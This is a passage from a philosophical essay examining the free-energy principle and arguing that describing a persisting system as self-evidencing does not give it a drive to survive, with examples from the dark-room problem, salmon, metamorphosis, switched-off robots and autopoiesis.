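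The reply is correct about the motion. But if a belief's accuracy makes no difference to what a system does, we can't infer from the system's behavior that it has an accurate belief. The first reading makes the belief accurate by definition. Friston and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in their 2022 exposition. In ordinary variational inference, a belief starts out wrong and the error shrinks, whereas here the error is zero from the start. They ask whether talk of inference is then just "teleological window-dressing". They answer that a system's most likely paths are also those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that engineers use to update estimates as data arrive. This shows that the system and the filter follow the same course, but not that the system contains anything that works like the filter.

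Friston and colleagues also say that Biehl and colleagues analysed the wrong quantity. In the newer version, beliefs belong to the average internal state for a given blanket state, which may differ from the actual internal state at any moment. Biehl and colleagues agree that this is a different proposal and that their counterexamples don't refute it, but they raise a new worry. The average internal state depends only on the blanket, so it cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. In that case, it isn't clear why we should attribute the belief to the inside.

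Aguilera and colleagues found a further problem with averages. The derivation uses the average movement of the external state over all occasions when the blanket is in a given state, but an observer would want to know how the best estimate of the external state changes as the blanket changes. The two differ in a simple example where an external variable and a sensor each return to zero at a rate of 1 per hour, pull on each other with strength 0.1, and have equal noise. When the sensor reads 1, the best estimate of the external variable is 0.1. Averaged over all such occasions, the external variable isn't moving, because its own return (−0.1) cancels the sensor's pull (+0.1). But the sensor is falling back towards zero, so the best estimate falls too, at about 0.1 per hour.

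In weakly interacting systems, they found that the two quantities agree only if there is no noise and the system observes its environment without affecting it. They simulated a case close to this, with very little noise and no effect on the environment, and the quantities still drifted apart as small errors accumulated.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already said in 2020 that inference appears only on average. They compared this to neuroscience experiments that average a brain's responses to many repetitions of the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues consider this too weak to be useful. They say that a population of animals might maximise fitness on average, but this would tell us little about what an individual animal does next, which depends on its own history. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that Aguilera and colleagues found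 a real ambiguity in how the theory describes the movement of the most likely state. But they argue that the critique misinterprets surprisal and free energy, particularly their slopes and minima.

On the evidence so far, I think the critics have the stronger argument about beliefs. The replies keep the equations by restricting the systems, using averages or stipulating that the beliefs are correct. The simpler result about the log density needs neither a blanket nor beliefs, so it still holds for any system with a steady state and the right kind of noise, including both the body at 37 degrees and the tea.

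These objections largely don't affect engineered agents. Biehl and colleagues say theirs don't apply to any approach that starts by assuming an agent that minimises free energy. Aguilera and colleagues say that active inference doesn't entirely depend on the mathematics they criticise, although they think it gets much of its "intellectual and rhetorical support" from that mathematics.

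## Whether describing a system as self-evidencing gives it a drive

A body that returns to 37 degrees and a cup of tea that returns to 20 both climb their own log density, which in this literature counts as seeking evidence for one's own existence. Someone who hears that phrase could easily conclude that both have a drive to go on existing. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Whatever persists has characteristic states.
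2. One can write its dynamics as a climb towards the more probable of those states.
3. A system that climbs in this way is seeking evidence for its own existence.
4. Whatever seeks evidence for its own existence has a drive to persist.

If describing a system as self-evidencing gave it a drive, everything that persists would have a drive to persist, including any robot that someone might want to switch off. This drive would be intrinsic, meaning that the system would tend to secure its own continuation as an end in itself.

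The first premise is close to a definition. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) starts from systems that settle into a set of characteristic states. A system that never settles doesn't count as a thing, so it can't be a counterexample. Ordinary persistence is looser, since a child persists for fifteen years without having a characteristic height. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) allows characteristic dynamics in place of characteristic states, so a typical course of growth would qualify.

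The second premise follows from the derivation, given its assumptions. It concerns how one can write the equations, which can take many forms for the same motion.

The argument fails because it uses "seeking" in two senses. In the third premise, the word means only that the system's regular flow points towards more probable states. In the fourth, it has to mean more, because a drive is supposed to explain what a system does when its continuation is at risk. If both premises use the weaker sense, the third is true but the fourth is false, since tea at room temperature seeks in that sense and has no drive to persist. The fourth becomes plausible if both use the stronger sense, but then the derivation doesn't establish the third.

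"Existence" also departs from its ordinary meaning. In their 2022 exposition, Friston and colleagues illustrate self-evidencing with a simulated arm that writes. They gave the arm a generative model in which a succession of points attracts its finger, and it produced a string of shapes like the letters j and a. They call this simulated self-evidencing because the arm follows the paths that characterise this kind of system. The arm's handwriting is the "evidence for its own existence", and the arm would meet the definition even if writing did nothing to keep it in working order.

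### The conditional reading

Friston and colleagues present the principle as an answer to the question of what things must do if they exist, which makes it conditional. A bachelor is unmarried by definition, but the definition doesn't give him a drive to stay unmarried. If he marries, he stops being a bachelor without violating the definition. Similarly, a system that stops returning to its characteristic states doesn't violate the free-energy principle, because it is no longer one of the systems that the principle describes.

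Suppose someone switches off a warehouse robot on Monday night. While it was running, its motors were usually at about 60 degrees and its battery between 20 and 90 per cent. By Tuesday the motors are at room temperature and the battery level hardly changes. The robot is now a different sort of thing, with different characteristic states. A physicist could apply the free-energy principle to the running robot and to the idle one, and would find "evidence-seeking" in both. The equations don't rank the running robot's probability density over states above the idle robot's.

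The path-based version leads to the same conclusion. If engineers built the robot so that a button cuts its power, then shutting down is by far its most probable path after someone presses it. Friston and colleagues say that one can interpret a system's most probable paths as its "preferred" ones. In that sense, this robot prefers to shut down when someone presses the button.

Friston and colleagues criticise as "disingenuous" the popular claim that the free-energy principle explains why living things resist the natural tendency towards disorder. They point out that the second law of thermodynamics, the source of this tendency, applies only to closed systems, whereas living things exchange energy and matter with their surroundings. The principle's basic derivation also applies to disorderly systems.

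Critics who call the principle a tautology are therefore about right where the mathematics is concerned, and Friston and colleagues partly accept the criticism. They add that the principle may be falsifiable as a claim about a particular class of real systems, since someone could discover that cells, for example, don't meet its conditions. A near-tautology can still help organise models. But if a statement holds for everything that persists simply because of what "persists" means, we can't use it to predict that any of those things will resist an attempt to end it.

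### Reading a goal into existence

Some authors hold that everything has the goal of existing. Roachford (2023), in *Ensoul*, a proposal for technologies that create further technologies, attributes this goal even to fundamental particles. Roachford uses "goal" as it is used in cybernetics, the study of control systems, where a thermostat has the goal of regulating a room's temperature. Roachford also rejects the usual distinction between having real goals and only behaving as if one had them.

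Roachford defines a goal as the desired result of a thing's behaviour. Anything that exists must behave in a way that allows it to exist, so existence is a result of its behaviour. Roachford then considers whether existence is also the desired result. If it is, Roachford says, observing the behaviour lets us measure the thing's intelligence, and if it isn't, we can measure only its incompetence. Roachford chooses the first answer because it fits what people commonly understand by intelligence.

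Radioactive atoms are a problem for the step from existing to behaving. Of 1,000 carbon-14 atoms, about 500 will remain after 5,730 years, but the survivors won't have done anything that the others failed to do. The final choice is also odd, because making intelligence easier to measure is no evidence that an assumption is true. If a thing's goal is something other than existing, we can still measure its intelligence by how well it achieves that goal.

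Roachford considers a soldier who dies to save a team, and replies that we should then study the team instead of the soldier, just as we see the death of skin cells as serving the body. This reply makes the claim very hard to test. Friston describes things nested inside other things, such as the cells in the brains of commuters in a city on a planet. If an observer can switch to a larger thing whenever a smaller one sacrifices itself, no sacrifice can count against the claim, which fits whether the soldier runs away to save himself or stays to save the team.

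*Ensoul* more usefully suggests measuring intelligence by how close a thing can come to destruction and still recover. Roachford notes that recovery requires the thing to change what it does, because its earlier behaviour led to the trouble. An observer can check whether its behaviour changes.

### Blocking the usual route

William James described a similar check in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way over or round it. The difference between the filings and Romeo appears only when there is an obstacle.

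To test for a drive to persist, we can find out how a system normally keeps going, block that route, and see whether it uses another that is still open. We can't predict the result from a density estimated from undisturbed behaviour. Two houses might both stay near 20 degrees all winter and have identical temperature histograms, although only one has a second heater that comes on if the first breaks. A fuller density that included behaviour after a heater breaks would show the difference. But each house would still move toward states that are more probable under its own density, so "evidence-seeking" would describe both.

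| System | What normally keeps it going | What blocks this | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Bonds between its minerals | A hammer splits it | The pieces lie where they fall |
| Candle flame | Its heat melts wax, which feeds it | The wax runs out | It goes out |
| Watt governor | A linkage lets it control a steam engine's speed | The linkage breaks | The engine runs at the wrong speed |
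| Bacterium | It feeds on glucose | The glucose runs out, but there is lactose | After a pause, it makes enzymes to digest lactose |
| Person | The pancreas releases insulin | The pancreas stops making insulin | The person injects insulin |

The rock clearly fails. The candle flame is a slightly harder case because it straightens up after a draught bends it, though it recovers by the usual route, with the wax still feeding it. A flame can also spread to paper that touches it, which might look like finding new fuel. But it would spread in the same way with plenty of wax left, so the spreading isn't a response to the block.

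A Watt governor has two balls on hinged arms, which spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The governor regulates the engine's speed and does nothing in particular to protect itself. If the linkage breaks, the balls still rise and fall but no longer move the valve. If an engineer added a second governor as a backup, the pair would cope with one broken linkage. A single backup shouldn't count for much as evidence of a drive, so the test has to block the system in a variety of ways, preferably including some that no designer prepared for.

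The bacterium does better because it has several ways to stay alive. When *Escherichia coli* runs out of glucose, it stops growing for a while and then switches to lactose. It can also swim towards higher concentrations of food. But evolution supplied these alternatives, and an individual cell that lacks a working gene for digesting lactose can't devise a substitute. Bacteria also don't always put their own survival first. Some strains produce a toxin that kills competitors, and the cells that release it burst and die.

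People can find ways to stay alive that evolution never supplied. Doctors first treated diabetes with insulin in 1922, and people who depend on it now plan their meals, carry supplies and order more before they run out. Such planning is much stronger evidence of a drive than any return to usual states.

Passing the test doesn't show that a drive is intrinsic, because a system may try to survive only to achieve another goal, just as a courier may need to stay alive to deliver a parcel. To find out, we would have to remove the other goals that depend on survival and see whether the effort to survive continues. This is rarely possible with people, since most of what they care about requires them to be alive. Failing the test can also be misleading if the system had no alternative available, since a diabetic prisoner without insulin may still want very much to live.

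### From "as if" to planning

Friston's 2019 monograph also distinguishes inert things, such as rocks, from autonomous ones, such as people, whose internal states matter for their behaviour. An astronomer can describe a planet's orbit without knowing what is happening on the planet, but a biologist predicting what a cell or an animal will do usually needs to know what is going on inside it.

In their 2022 exposition, Friston and colleagues distinguish candle flames from concierges by their amount of randomness. They use "particle" for anything with a Markov blanket, including a person. A concierge counts as a precise particle because the noise of single nerve cells averages out across thousands of them, which makes the person's responses predictable. Precise particles look as if they choose their actions by expected free energy. But predictability can't be enough for planning in the ordinary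 sense, since planets are also very predictable. According to the exposition, the theory also applies straightforwardly only to systems with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory states, which excludes very simple things.

Friston and colleagues distinguish further kinds of particle in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. An active particle has active states, through which it can affect its surroundings, and an inert particle has none. Random fluctuations disturb a dissipative particle but not a conservative one. In a strange particle, active states influence internal states only through sensory states, whereas in an ordinary particle they do so directly.

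Someone reaching for a cup in the dark is roughly in the position of a strange particle. The brain sends commands to the muscles but learns where the hand is through signals from the skin, joints and muscles, so it has to infer the hand's position as well as the cup's. Friston and colleagues reason that a strange particle therefore has beliefs about its own actions and their consequences, which make it look as if it seeks information and pursues preferences. Even here they are cautious, writing of "apparent autonomy or agency" and saying that strange particles may be apt for describing sentient behaviour.

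In "Am I Self-Conscious?" (2018), Friston had made the related suggestion that a mind comes into being when self-evidencing has "temporal thickness", meaning that a system makes inferences about the consequences of its possible actions.

This gradation counts against the fourth premise, because everything in the theory's scope is self-evidencing, yet Friston requires further conditions for anything like agency. Those conditions also matter for the blocked-route test, since a system that can compare possible futures can choose another route when the usual one is blocked.

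The ability to compare futures doesn't determine which of them a system prefers, though. A strange particle disfavours a future to the extent that the sensations it would bring have high surprisal, given the paths that characterise that particle. Friston and colleagues simulate an agent that looks at a picture and has three hypotheses about it: that it shows an upright, inverted or rotated face. The agent makes eight eye movements, choosing each by expected free energy, and becomes increasingly confident that the face is upright. It chooses its actions by their likely consequences, but none of its hypotheses is about being switched off, so it can't prefer one future to another because of whether it would be switched off.

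### Whose model it is

Attributing beliefs and preferences to a system assumes that the system has a model, but several critics think the model belongs to the scientist. In "The Math Is Not the Territory" (2021), the philosopher Mel Andrews argued that the free-energy principle is a modelling framework, which scientists must interpret before it describes anything in particular. On this view, the mathematics alone doesn't describe any bacterium or robot, so it can't show that one has a drive.

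Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, tested the idea on the Watt governor, which philosophers had often used as an example of control without internal representations. They wrote a generative model in which the governor observes the angle of its own arms, *ψ*, and expects it to settle at a value *ψ*₀. Under some simplifying assumptions, the action that reduces free energy changes at the rate

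$$\dot a=-\sin(\psi_0)\,\pi\,(\psi-\psi_0)$$

Here *π* is the precision of the governor's supposed observations, or one divided by the variance of their noise. Ordinary mechanics gives the engine's acceleration near its steady speed as

$$\dot\omega=-\sin(\psi_0)\,\frac{k}{I}\,(\psi-\psi_0)$$

where *k* relates the position of the arms to the engine's torque and *I* is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. Baltieri and colleagues set *π* equal to *k*/*I*, which makes the two formulas identical. For example, if *ψ*₀ is 30 degrees, *k*/*I* is 4 and the arms are 0.1 radians too high, both formulas give −0.2, so the engine's speed falls by 0.2 radians per second each second.

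Under this match, if an engineer doubled the flywheel's moment of inertia, the variance of the governor's supposed observation noise would also double, even though the arms had not changed. The noise is a term in the scientists' description, and Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for the model inside the governor would be a category mistake. They also note that one could equally call the engine the agent and the governor its environment.

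Bruineberg and other colleagues later raised a similar objection to Markov blankets, in "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022). *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) summarises the objection as a distinction between "Pearl blankets", which are statistical tools for analysing a complex system, and "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be, or at least approximate, real boundaries such as the edge of a cell. The mistake is to find a Pearl blanket in a model and conclude that the organism has a Friston blanket. This matters for the argument about drives because the blanket is supposed to mark off the "self" whose existence is in question.

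Seth and colleagues accept the warning but think the distinction is too sharp. A scientist can begin by using a blanket as a tool, then make increasingly specific claims about the real mechanism by adding details such as how a cell produces its own boundary. They also say that the governor is a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, whereas a brain that predicts its sensations is better described as having a model. They propose that scientists can justifiably say a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions.

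Fever shows how such a prediction might work. Chemical signals act on nerve cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and raise the temperature that the body defends. Someone at 37.5 degrees may then shiver and pull up the blankets until they reach 39. The hypothesis that the brain has an adjustable target predicts both responses, whereas a long-run density over temperature alone would suggest the opposite, because it peaks around 37. By the criterion that Seth and colleagues propose, this is a good reason to say that the body has a target of its own. The free-energy description of the governor does not meet this criterion, because Baltieri and colleagues chose its constants to reproduce what mechanics already predicted.

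An engineer can check whether a software agent uses a model by editing the model and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. When an engineer swaps the preferences in the shivering agent's memory, the agent usually leaves its coat off, whereas the steam engine would have run exactly as before if Baltieri and colleagues had written a different *ψ*₀ in their equations. The agent therefore has a model in a sense that the governor doesn't. If the engineer wrote the agent's preferences explicitly, anyone can read the file to see whether they include staying switched on.

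## Where characteristic states and survival come apart

An engineer can leave survival out of a robot's preferences. The states an animal usually occupies are mostly the ones that keep it alive, but a state can be typical for an animal and still threaten its survival. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* gives the example of a person with a temperature of 39.8 degrees whose body adjusts until it expects that temperature. The fever would no longer be surprising, but the person would still not live for long.

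### The dark-room problem

Animals don't find an empty, dark, silent room and stay there, although an animal that minimises surprisal apparently should, because nothing happens in such a room. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

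In the conversation, Friston answers that the objection confuses two quantities. One is the variety of the sensory input itself, which is its entropy. The other is the average surprisal of that input under the animal's own model *m*,

$$-\sum_s r(s)\,\ln p(s\mid m)$$

where *r*(*s*) is how often the input *s* occurs. Suppose a meadow presents ten kinds of scene equally often, and the room presents only darkness. A meadow animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and each scene 0.095. A cave animal's model gives darkness 0.99 and each scene 0.001.

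| Quantity (nats) | Dark room | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the input | 0 | 2.30 |
| Average surprisal for the meadow animal | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| Average surprisal for the cave animal | 0.01 | 6.91 |

An animal adapted to meadows has higher surprisal in a dark room than at home, even though the room has no variety, so it leaves. An animal adapted to caves stays, and Friston points out that such animals exist. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* concludes that the dark-room problem is only a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

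The arithmetic answers the original puzzle, but it doesn't account for whether the room contains food. If the meadow animal's model had given darkness a probability of 0.99, the animal would have stayed in the room and starved with very low surprisal. Friston would reply that evolution removes animals with models like that. He says "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", and adds that the tautology is deliberate and resembles the one in natural selection. The animal therefore leaves because darkness is unusual for it, and survival enters the explanation through selection over many generations, which gave the animal its model.

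Thornton doubted that this left the principle with much content. He imagined four robots that film football matches and all minimise surprisal, but calculate probabilities in different ways. When a pink patch appears, one robot moves about to sharpen its edge and hits a barrier, another does nothing, the third wanders off and finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. Friston replied that only one robot would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objected that someone must first decide what job the robots have and how long to average over. According to Friston, the job is simply to minimise free energy over time. By that standard, a robot with a model suited to a dark cupboard could have lower average free energy than all four without filming a match.

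### Hunger, optimism and curiosity

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone renewed the objection to the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error, the mismatch between expected and actual input. They cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who pointed out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies. Someone who predicts this accurately has no prediction error to correct by eating, so on this theory hunger gives them no reason to leave the room.

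A defender can answer that people also predict their own behaviour and expect not to linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this answer is either false, because people may have no such expectation, or trivially true, because a similar expectation could explain anything. One could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcing", used this way, explained nothing.

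Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some expectations are optimistic and very resistant to evidence. During a famine, the body still expects adequate blood sugar. It holds this expectation with high precision (confidence), so hunger doesn't revise it and the person has to look for food. This is a good answer for blood sugar, because physiologists can find out which level the body defends without first observing the behavior that the expectation is meant to explain, such as a person leaving a room.

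The appeal to expectations works less well beyond bodily needs. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a feeding drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it meets every bodily expectation, and still doubt that anyone would stay. A defender could add optimistic expectations about friends and hikes, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, and the theory was supposed to replace wants with predictions. People also try to prevent some of the things they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to keep an eye on him, but if his prediction were self-fulfilling, it should make him drink more.

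In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely instead on the information term in expected free energy. An agent soon learns everything there is to learn in a dark room, so plans that lead outside score better. They say such models make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements.

Curiosity can't be the whole answer, because an agent that already knows both the room and the outside world has nothing to learn in either. Its choice between them then has to depend on its preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* therefore combines expected free energy with a preference for the situations that a human body expects.

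Sun and Firestone also ask how far ahead the agent should look. They give the example of a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip and has little time left to use what she learns. The formula can account for this trip because its information term counts what an agent would learn whether or not the agent lives to use it. But Seth and colleagues justify that term by saying that learning now reduces surprisal later, which hardly applies to the patient. The example also shows that an agent can seek information without taking care to protect itself.

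### Organisms that risk death or bring it about

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, comments on this exchange that describing a phenomenon mathematically, however precisely, does not show that we have found its mechanism. We can apply a similar standard to organisms whose behaviour risks killing them. A model may explain that behaviour if we can find out what the model contains without looking at the behaviour, but if the behaviour is our only evidence for the model, the model just redescribes it.

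When a man with no training jumps between two rooftops while a friend films him, he is not doing something typical of humans or anything that obviously helps keep him alive. A defender of the free-energy principle can apply it to this one man over the few minutes before the jump, and say that he underestimates the danger. That could be a real explanation, because we could check it by asking him beforehand how likely he is to fall. If it is right, jumping is sensible according to his own model, even though it might kill him.

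The defender could also say that the jumper wants to find out whether he can make the jump. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that he can. Suppose also that an active inference agent in his place has a preference distribution with 0.95 on being unhurt and 0.05 on being hurt. Staying put would certainly leave the agent unhurt, so its expected free energy is −ln 0.95 = 0.05. Jumping scores 0.35 on preference alone, but the agent would also gain 0.33 nats of information, which reduces the score to 0.02. The agent favours the lower score, so it jumps. If the distribution had put 0.99 on being unhurt, jumping would have scored 0.14 and staying 0.01, and the agent would have stayed. Curiosity therefore explains the jump only if we have separate evidence of how strongly the jumper prefers to be unhurt.

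Another possible reason people take greater and greater risks is that their brains respond weakly to ordinary rewards, so they need stronger stimulation to feel the same thrill. Researchers have linked thrill-seeking to the dopamine system, which they can study directly. An individual's physiology over months or years could explain the behaviour, and free energy adds little to that explanation.

Programmed cell death needs a different defence, because the cells destroy themselves as a normal part of development. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* produces 1,090 non-reproductive cells, and 131 of them kill themselves. A defender has to argue that the whole worm, rather than each cell, keeps its characteristic form, and that it does so by losing cells. But mutant worms that keep nearly all of these cells still live, so the worm's survival doesn't depend on their deaths.

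The defence works better for people. Cell death separates an embryo's fingers and removes many damaged cells that might otherwise grow into tumours. But biologists explained cell death by finding the genes and signals that cause it, and we can't predict which cells will die from the fact that a body keeps its characteristic form. The mathematics also doesn't give the body priority over the tumour, since a tumour cell that doesn't respond to a signal to die stays in its own characteristic states for longer than a healthy cell that responds.

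Sockeye, a species of Pacific salmon, stop eating when they return from the sea, swim upriver, spawn and die soon afterwards. Age alone doesn't explain their deaths. Kokanee, a form of sockeye that lives in lakes, usually die at around four, but in 1961 O. H. Robertson reported that some survived for about eight years after he castrated them when young.

Here a defender must appeal to the lineage over many generations. *Answering Schrödinger's question* does this by treating natural selection itself as a process that minimises free energy. The usual evolutionary explanation is that a fish with little chance of making the journey twice does best to put everything into one attempt. Biologists can check this explanation against Atlantic salmon, some of which survive spawning and return. Calling selection "free-energy minimisation" doesn't let us predict which species will die after spawning,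 so on its own it only redescribes the case. The path-based version of the principle also fits the salmon too easily, because a sockeye's most probable path includes dying after spawning.

Suicide is harder for a defender to explain, since usually no larger system clearly benefits, and an appeal to the species would show only that some people die this way. The remaining option is to appeal to the individual at a particular time. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that in hunger strikers and martyrs, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than expectations about the body. A similar account of suicide might give high precision to an expectation of relief from suffering.

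Precision can help explain what people feel and do. In placebo studies, experimenters changed how confident people were that they would get relief, and this changed the placebo's effect. If researchers could measure precision before a hunger strike and use it to predict who would hold out, it would help explain the refusal to eat. But if they infer high precision from the strike itself, they are only restating that the person refused food. An account of suicide would also have to allow for change, since suicidal crises often pass and about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

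### Agents that live for variety

Perhaps an agent could come to avoid death without any preference for survival. Some researchers have built agents that aim only to keep the widest variety of future paths open. For such an agent, the value of a state *s* is

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where *H*(*A* | *s*ₜ) is the entropy of its actions at time *t*, and *H*(*S*′ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the entropy of the state that follows. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each counts, and the discount *γ* makes later steps count for less.

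In simulations, these agents stay alive and even appear to pursue goals. Kiefer, who compares them with active inference agents, attributes this to the simulations representing death as a permanent state with no variety. For example, if a living agent always has four equally likely moves, its actions have an entropy of 1.39 nats per step. With *α* at 1, *β* at 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, staying alive has a value of 13.9 and death has a value of 0.

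A real death has more entropy, because the organism's boundary with its surroundings breaks down and its molecules disperse. Suppose the scattered remains have 1,000 equally likely next states at every step, the living agent's moves have entirely predictable results, and *β* is 1. Living on is still worth 13.9, but death is now worth 69.1, so an agent that valued variety would choose to die.

Setting *β* back to 0, the default in the original experiments, makes death worthless again, because the remains take no actions. But this works only because the experimenters have decided which variables are the agent's actions and which belong to the world. Kiefer therefore argues that death should attract these agents unless they start with a distinction between self and world. Active inference agents instead avoid death because leaving their preferred bodily states, which the modeller also supplies,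 gives them a high free energy.

Kiefer adds that, on the longest timescale, all agents gather evidence for a model of the universe in which the boundaries between them have disappeared. On that timescale, even the death of every organism counts as self-evidencing.

### What persists when a system changes form

These cases depend on our being able to tell when a system has ended, which metamorphosis makes harder. A tobacco hornworm caterpillar crawls and chews leaves. Much of its body then breaks down inside the pupa, and a moth emerges that flies and drinks nectar. The insect is alive throughout, but hardly any of the caterpillar's characteristic states remain. Yet in 2008, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported that hornworms that had learned to avoid a smell late in the caterpillar stage still avoided it as moths.

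In *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems*, Albarracin and Sakthivadivel (2025) describe identity as constant self-reconfiguration. A system may resist a disturbance (inertia), return to its old state (elasticity) or settle into a new stable pattern (plasticity).

They connect inertia with low noise, which they interpret as the system's precise belief about itself. In the earlier temperature example, halving the noise strength would make an hour at 38 degrees 7.4 times less probable than the most likely path, instead of 2.7 times, so the body would stay closer to its usual course.

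Plasticity requires several stable patterns and something that moves the system between them. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel use a simple model of a magnet, in which the typical state depends on the temperature. Iron, for instance, loses its magnetisation above about 770 °C, though the same physical laws govern it at every temperature. One could describe metamorphosis the same way, with the caterpillar and the moth as two stable patterns and hormones in place of temperature.

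The same description fits death, because a dead animal also settles into new stable states. To count metamorphosis as survival, we have to say what carries over between forms. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel compare identity to nested Russian dolls, where the outer dolls change and the innermost stays the same. A person's innermost doll might be their deepest values. The moth's might be its genome, but a dead moth also keeps its genome for a while. Unbroken metabolism better distinguishes metamorphosis from death, but that criterion comes from biology, and nobody has derived it from surprisal. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel note that the free-energy principle assumes there is a thing to describe.

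Even metabolism may almost stop. Wood frogs freeze in winter and their hearts stop beating, but in spring they thaw and hop away. We couldn't tell from a frozen frog's present activity whether its life was over, so we would need to know whether it could revive.

### A machine that is off every night

Suppose a cleaning robot works from six in the morning until ten at night, and a guard switches it off for the other eight hours. It spends a third of its time off, so a density estimated over several months would give that state a surprisal of only 1.10 nats. If we include the time of day, being off at night is even less surprising. If the guard forgets one night in a hundred, being off at eleven at night has a surprisal of 0.01 nats, and being on has a surprisal of 4.61 nats.

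Friston says in the dark-room conversation that "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently". This robot is frequently off, so it would depart from its characteristic behaviour if it blocked the guard's hand at ten o'clock. A backup generator may be off for 99.9 per cent of its existence, so running is the surprising state. This doesn't give either machine a drive to be off, just as usually being on wouldn't give it a drive to keep running.

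A defender could reply that the robot's whole daily cycle is characteristic, including the restart at six, so switching it off for good would break the pattern, as a frog's failure to thaw would. But on the last evening the guard presses the usual button at the usual time, and the robot enters its usual off state. Its behaviour becomes unusual only at six the next morning, when it fails to start and can no longer do anything about it. To resist only on the last evening, the robot would have to predict that nobody would switch it on again and prefer a future in which it was running. That preference can't come from a record of its usual states, because the record includes every night it was off.

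## Whether living things have a stake in survival that the principle misses

A cleaning robot switched off overnight still has intact motors and memory in the morning. A rabbit whose metabolism stopped would soon be dead, and its tissues would begin to break down. Both have characteristic states while they are functioning, so both count as self-evidencing. Some philosophers and biologists think this definition leaves out what makes survival matter to the rabbit. Many of them work in the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that explains minds through what living bodies do to stay alive.

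### Parts that need rebuilding

A system is precarious if it decays unless its own activity keeps rebuilding its parts. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 copies of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and half of any batch breaks down within 48 hours. The cell has to make about 14.4 copies an hour to replace the ones it loses. If it stopped making them, 500 copies would remain after two days and 88 after a week. The machinery that makes enzymes decays too, so a cell that stops for too long cannot restart.

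While production continues, the number of copies *n* changes on average at the hourly rate

$$\frac{dn}{dt}=14.4-0.0144\,n$$

At 1,000 copies, the cell makes as many copies as it loses. At 1,100, it loses 1.4 more an hour than it makes, so the number drifts back toward 1,000, which is enough for self-evidencing.

Now suppose a technician keeps the same enzyme in a dish of lifeless fluid, where it breaks down just as fast, and a pump adds 14.4 copies an hour. If the pump and the cell both add copies at random moments, the enzyme count has the same long-run distribution in both, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. Any given count therefore has the same surprisal in the dish as in the cell, although only the cell makes its own enzymes. A wider description that included the pump and the cell's machinery would give the dish and the cell different probability densities. But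 a working pump would be as characteristic of the dish as working machinery is of the cell, so surprisal would still not distinguish parts a system makes from parts it receives.

### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that continually regenerates itself, produces the system's components, and makes the system a distinct unit in physical space. A bacterium fits this definition because its chemistry produces the molecules that sustain that chemistry, including those of the membrane that separates the bacterium from the surrounding water.

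Autopoiesis requires more than lasting a long time. A salt crystal forms by itself in brine and can keep its shape for years, but it does not go on producing whatever made it. In "Life as we know it", Friston presented autopoiesis as a result of his mathematics, since a system with a steady state and a Markov blanket appears to maintain its own structure. But that describes persistence, which the crystal also has. Friston acknowledged in the article that a living thing must differ from a petrified stone in some further way.

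Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio gave a more exact account of self-making in 2015, which they called closure of constraints. A constraint alters a process but stays unchanged on the timescale of that process. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction in a fraction of a second and is then ready for the next one. Over days the enzyme breaks down, and the cell has to replace it. The enzyme depends on any other constraint that shapes how it is replaced. A set of constraints has closure when each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other in the set depends on it.

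A simplified bacterium illustrates the definition:

| Constraint | What it does | What its replacement or repair depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Stops useful molecules from leaking away | Enzymes that make its fats |
| Enzymes | Speed up reactions | Ribosomes, and the membrane that keeps their ingredients together |
| Ribosomes | Assemble proteins from amino acids | DNA, and enzymes that copy its instructions |
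| DNA | Fixes the order of the amino acids | Enzymes that copy and repair it |

If the ribosomes fail, the cell makes no new enzymes, and without enzymes it can't maintain its membrane or its DNA. Closure means that the parts that channel the flow of food and waste through the cell also rebuild one another. The bacterium still isn't self-sufficient, because it has to take in food and get rid of waste.

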